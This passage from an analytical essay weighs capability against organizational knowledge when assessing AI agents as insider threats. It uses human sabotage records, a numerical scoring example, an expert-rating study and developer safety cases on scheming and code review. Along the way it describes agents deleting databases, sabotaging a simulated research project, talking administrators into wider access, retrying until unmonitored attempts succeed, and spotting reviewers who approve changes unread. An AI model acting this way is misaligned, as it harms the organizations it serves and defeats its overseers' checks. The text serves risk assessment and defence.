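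In the sabotage files, by contrast, most of the saboteurs could program, as far as the researchers knew, so there were very few unskilled people to compare them with. Nobody in either set of files had abilities like those of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Knowledge has a restricted range too, because every insider in the files had worked for or with the victim and so knew something about it. The human records therefore don't show how much harm someone could do with almost no knowledge of the organization. An agent may know nothing about a company beyond its name, as in Anthropic's tests, or it may have read the whole mail archive.

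Martin and Mercer also argue that a model's training data has probably included every publicly known insider case, so an agent may already know most of the methods in the files. The clerks who committed those frauds had mostly worked out one method each, in one office. An agent's general knowledge of methods could make up for some of what it doesn't know about its own employer.

Range restriction weakens the argument for contextual knowledge without showing that capability matters more. Range restriction is also a smaller problem for some agents than for others. The agents that deleted databases used ordinary commands and access they already had, as most human saboteurs did. The human cases may be a fair guide to an agent of modest ability doing routine office work, but they are a much worse guide to a highly capable agent that is deliberately trying to do harm.

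### How quickly an agent can learn

Organizational knowledge sets long-serving employees apart because people acquire it slowly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro learned enough in one session to sabotage the simulated research project.

If a capable agent can learn an organization in hours, a low score for contextual knowledge offers little reassurance, because the agent may know far more within days of the assessment. Its capability stays roughly the same until the company changes the agent's model or tools. On this view, a company should give more weight to capability, partly because capability determines how fast the agent will gain context.

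Barrett and colleagues list a version of this objection among the unresolved problems in their safety case and rate it as highly severe. Developers often test a model on its own, but a working agent also has tools, memory and accumulated context, any of which might make it better at hiding its actions.

One reply is that much of what employees know is not written down, and the developers in METR's first trial reported that their AI tools lacked such knowledge. An agent with access to every document may still not know which supervisor leaves her computer unlocked. However, records can reveal habits that nobody wrote down. If a payment system shows that a manager approved 40 invoices in two minutes, an agent could infer that he doesn't read them.

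Another reply is that an agent can learn only from what it can reach. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving each agent a short-lived identity with permissions for a single task, instead of all the permissions of the person who started it. They propose this to limit the damage from one agent and to make the logs easier to interpret, but it would also limit how much an agent could read. These restrictions wouldn't help if the company passed each agent's notes to the next one.

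Companies have reasons not to apply such limits strictly. Martin and Mercer point out that organizations often choose AI systems because they can process far more data than people can, so these systems tend to get broad access. They also note that an agent might persuade a systems manager to widen its access by claiming that it couldn't otherwise do its work. The request would be hard to refuse because the claim would often be true.

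An agent may not need to understand the organization if it can make enough attempts. Barrett and colleagues list the possibility that an agent could try one configuration after another until something succeeds. This would be a poor strategy for a clerk, who may lose her job the first time she guesses wrong about an audit. For an agent, a failed attempt has little consequence if nobody is watching closely, as in the Medicare breach. Where monitoring is good, knowing what the monitors look for matters more.

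### Combining capability and context

Whether context matters more than capability also depends on how the two combine to produce harm. In a hypothetical example with scores from 0 to 1, Agent X is highly capable but knows little about the company (0.9 for capability, 0.2 for context), while Agent Y is less capable but knows the company well (0.5 and 0.8).

If capability and context can substitute for each other, a company might average them. Agent X scores (0.9 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.55, and agent Y scores (0.5 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.65. If harm requires both, multiplying makes more sense because a zero on either gives a total of zero. Agent X scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and agent Y scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If either is enough alone, as when an agent breaks into a company it has no prior knowledge of, only the larger score counts.

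Now suppose each agent learns a share, equal to its capability, of the context it lacks. Agent X lacks 0.8 and learns 90% of that, so its context rises to 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92. Agent Y lacks 0.2 and learns half of that, so its context rises to 0.90.

| Rule | X at first | Y at first | X after learning | Y after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
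| Larger of the two | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Agent Y looks more dangerous at first under two of the three rules, but after learning, agent X looks more dangerous under all three. Under the product rule, agent X's score more than quadruples, while agent Y's barely changes. A company that assessed both agents only on their first day and multiplied each agent's scores would rank them in the wrong order for the rest of their time there.

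If the score is an average, the ranking also depends on the weights. Agent X at first scores higher than agent Y if context gets less than 40% of the weight, and lower if it gets more. If the score is a product, raising context by 0.1 adds 0.09 to agent X's score and 0.05 to agent Y's, while raising capability by 0.1 adds 0.02 to agent X's score and 0.08 to agent Y's. Each agent gains more from the factor it has less of, so neither factor is more important for agents in general.

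The product also depends on how much of the missing context is unwritten. Suppose that only part of it is in records the agents can reach, and each agent learns a share of that part equal to its capability. If half is in the records, agent X reaches 0.50 and agent Y reaches 0.43, so agent X is still ahead. If only a quarter is, agent X reaches 0.34 and agent Y reaches 0.41. Agent X leads only when more than about 37% of the missing context is in the records. For a company, the practical question is therefore how much of its employees' knowledge an agent could find in its files.

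The score can also include access as a third factor. If the company halved agent X's access after the agent had learned everything available to it, and the score fell in proportion, agent X would score 0.41, just below agent Y's 0.45.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities on a scale that would justify multiplying them. Multiplication needs a true zero, and it isn't clear what zero contextual knowledge would be, since a model knows from its training how companies usually work. Adding 0.6 to both agents' original context scores, to allow for this general knowledge, would leave the gap between those scores unchanged but put agent X ahead, with 0.72 against 0.70. The example shows which assumptions a ranking depends on, but a company could not use it to score real agents.

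### How experts weigh the signs of insider risk

One way to get weights is to ask experts, as Greitzer, Purl and colleagues did for human insiders in *Modeling Expert Judgments of Insider Threat Using Ontology Structure* (2019). They had built SOFIT, a classification of factors that may signal insider risk. It has 271 factors about individuals and 49 about organizations, including unusual data transfers, disgruntlement, money trouble and poor job evaluations.

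Thirteen experts rated 202 of the individual factors from 0 (no concern) to 100 (gravest concern). Seven of them then each ranked 45 invented cases by how worrying they were. Each case listed two to five factors, for example that an employee had resigned, was extremely discontented and had moved a large amount of data. Greitzer and colleagues tested how well five formulas accounted for the 315 rankings.

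| Formula | Share of variation in rankings explained |
|---|---|
| Count the factors in the case | 26% |
| Count the factors, weighted by their role in an incident | 42% |
| Add up the experts' ratings of each factor | 48% |
| Count the factors, weighted by their category | 54% |
| Give every factor its own fitted weight | 76% |

The experts treated some factors as much more serious than others, since adding up their ratings worked nearly twice as well as simple counting. The last two figures are inflated because the researchers chose those weights to fit the same rankings. Adjusting for the 29 category weights lowers 54% to about 49%, roughly the same as the sum of ratings. If the last formula had a weight for each of the 202 factors, it would explain about 64% of the variation in random rankings of 315 cases, on average.

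All five formulas add factors together. The researchers did not test whether the experts multiplied them, for example by treating a grudge as harmless in someone with no access to anything important. The study therefore can't help us choose between the average and the product.

It also can't establish the relative importance of knowledge and skill, because none of the 29 categories measures either one. The largest weights went to unusual data transfers, unusual network activity and major security violations, which are signs of what a person is doing. Radical beliefs and personality had weights at or near zero. Some factors are technical, such as deleting audit logs, but deleting a log may take very little skill.

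Greitzer and colleagues say that their results predict expert judgment, and that only real cases with known outcomes could show whether the factors predict incidents. A company that used the same method to score AI agents would learn how experts on human insiders think about agents, and those experts' judgments may simply reflect the assumption that agents resemble employees.

### What developers' frameworks weigh

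AI developers mostly weigh capability. Gekker and colleagues report that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds that trigger a formal review or stronger safeguards when a model gains certain abilities. They cite the 2024 and 2025 versions of these frameworks, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so some details will have changed.

A developer can test a model's hacking or research ability before release, but it can't know what each customer will let the model read. The customer knows what the model can read but usually can't test it for dangerous capabilities. Each therefore has half of the information needed for a score combining capability and access. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers publish the conditions under which their safety claims hold, known ways the model fails, and test results that customers can use to design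 their own checks. They say developers don't currently provide safety cases of this kind.

Gekker and colleagues want companies that use agents to apply thresholds too, and to monitor each agent according to its capability and its setting. They also want new abilities, such as changing live systems, connecting to outside services or creating other agents, to prompt a review. Each of these abilities depends on what the company permits as well as on what the model can do.

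Google DeepMind has come closer to weighing what a model knows. Barrett and colleagues describe the company's 2025 safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that the developer or user did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled person. It presented tests suggesting that its model had neither.

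Google DeepMind's rule required both stealth and situational awareness, so it worked much like the product in the scoring example, in which a low score on either factor makes the risk low. Barrett and colleagues object that an agent might cause harm without stealth by acting faster than people can respond, or without situational awareness by trying one thing after another. They also found the test evidence weak. On two of the five stealth tasks, for instance, the comparison with people gave the opposite result.

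Situational awareness in this safety case also covers some contextual knowledge, because Google DeepMind's definition includes whether the model seeks out information about its current setting and how people oversee it there. A test of a model's general ability to do this still measures capability. It shows whether the model could find out how a company supervises its agents, but not how much it would find in a particular company's files. Apollo Research recommends testing models under the specific conditions of their intended use, which would measure capability and context together.

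In the code-checking section of their safety case, Barrett and colleagues assume an agent with both technical skill and organizational knowledge, so they don't weigh one against the other. They assume it writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, has read all the company's code and its history, knows the whole review process, and can spread a harmful change across many small contributions. The company would have to show that its checks catch a set share of such changes when testers plant them.

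This approach works whichever factor matters more, because it assumes a high level of both. It could be expensive, and a company might pay for checks its actual agent would never need. It is also untested, since RobotCorp is fictional and Barrett and colleagues have neither set the share nor gathered the evidence.

Their safety claim covers three months, and RobotCorp must repeat its tests if it changes the model, the software around it or the agent's permissions. They do not list new knowledge about the company as a reason to retest, unless the agent's stored memory counts as part of the software. This makes sense for the code checks, which already assume that the agent knows everything about the code and its review. But an agent that also learned which engineers approve changes without reading them would be more dangerous than the one RobotCorp tested, even with the same model, software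 and permissions.
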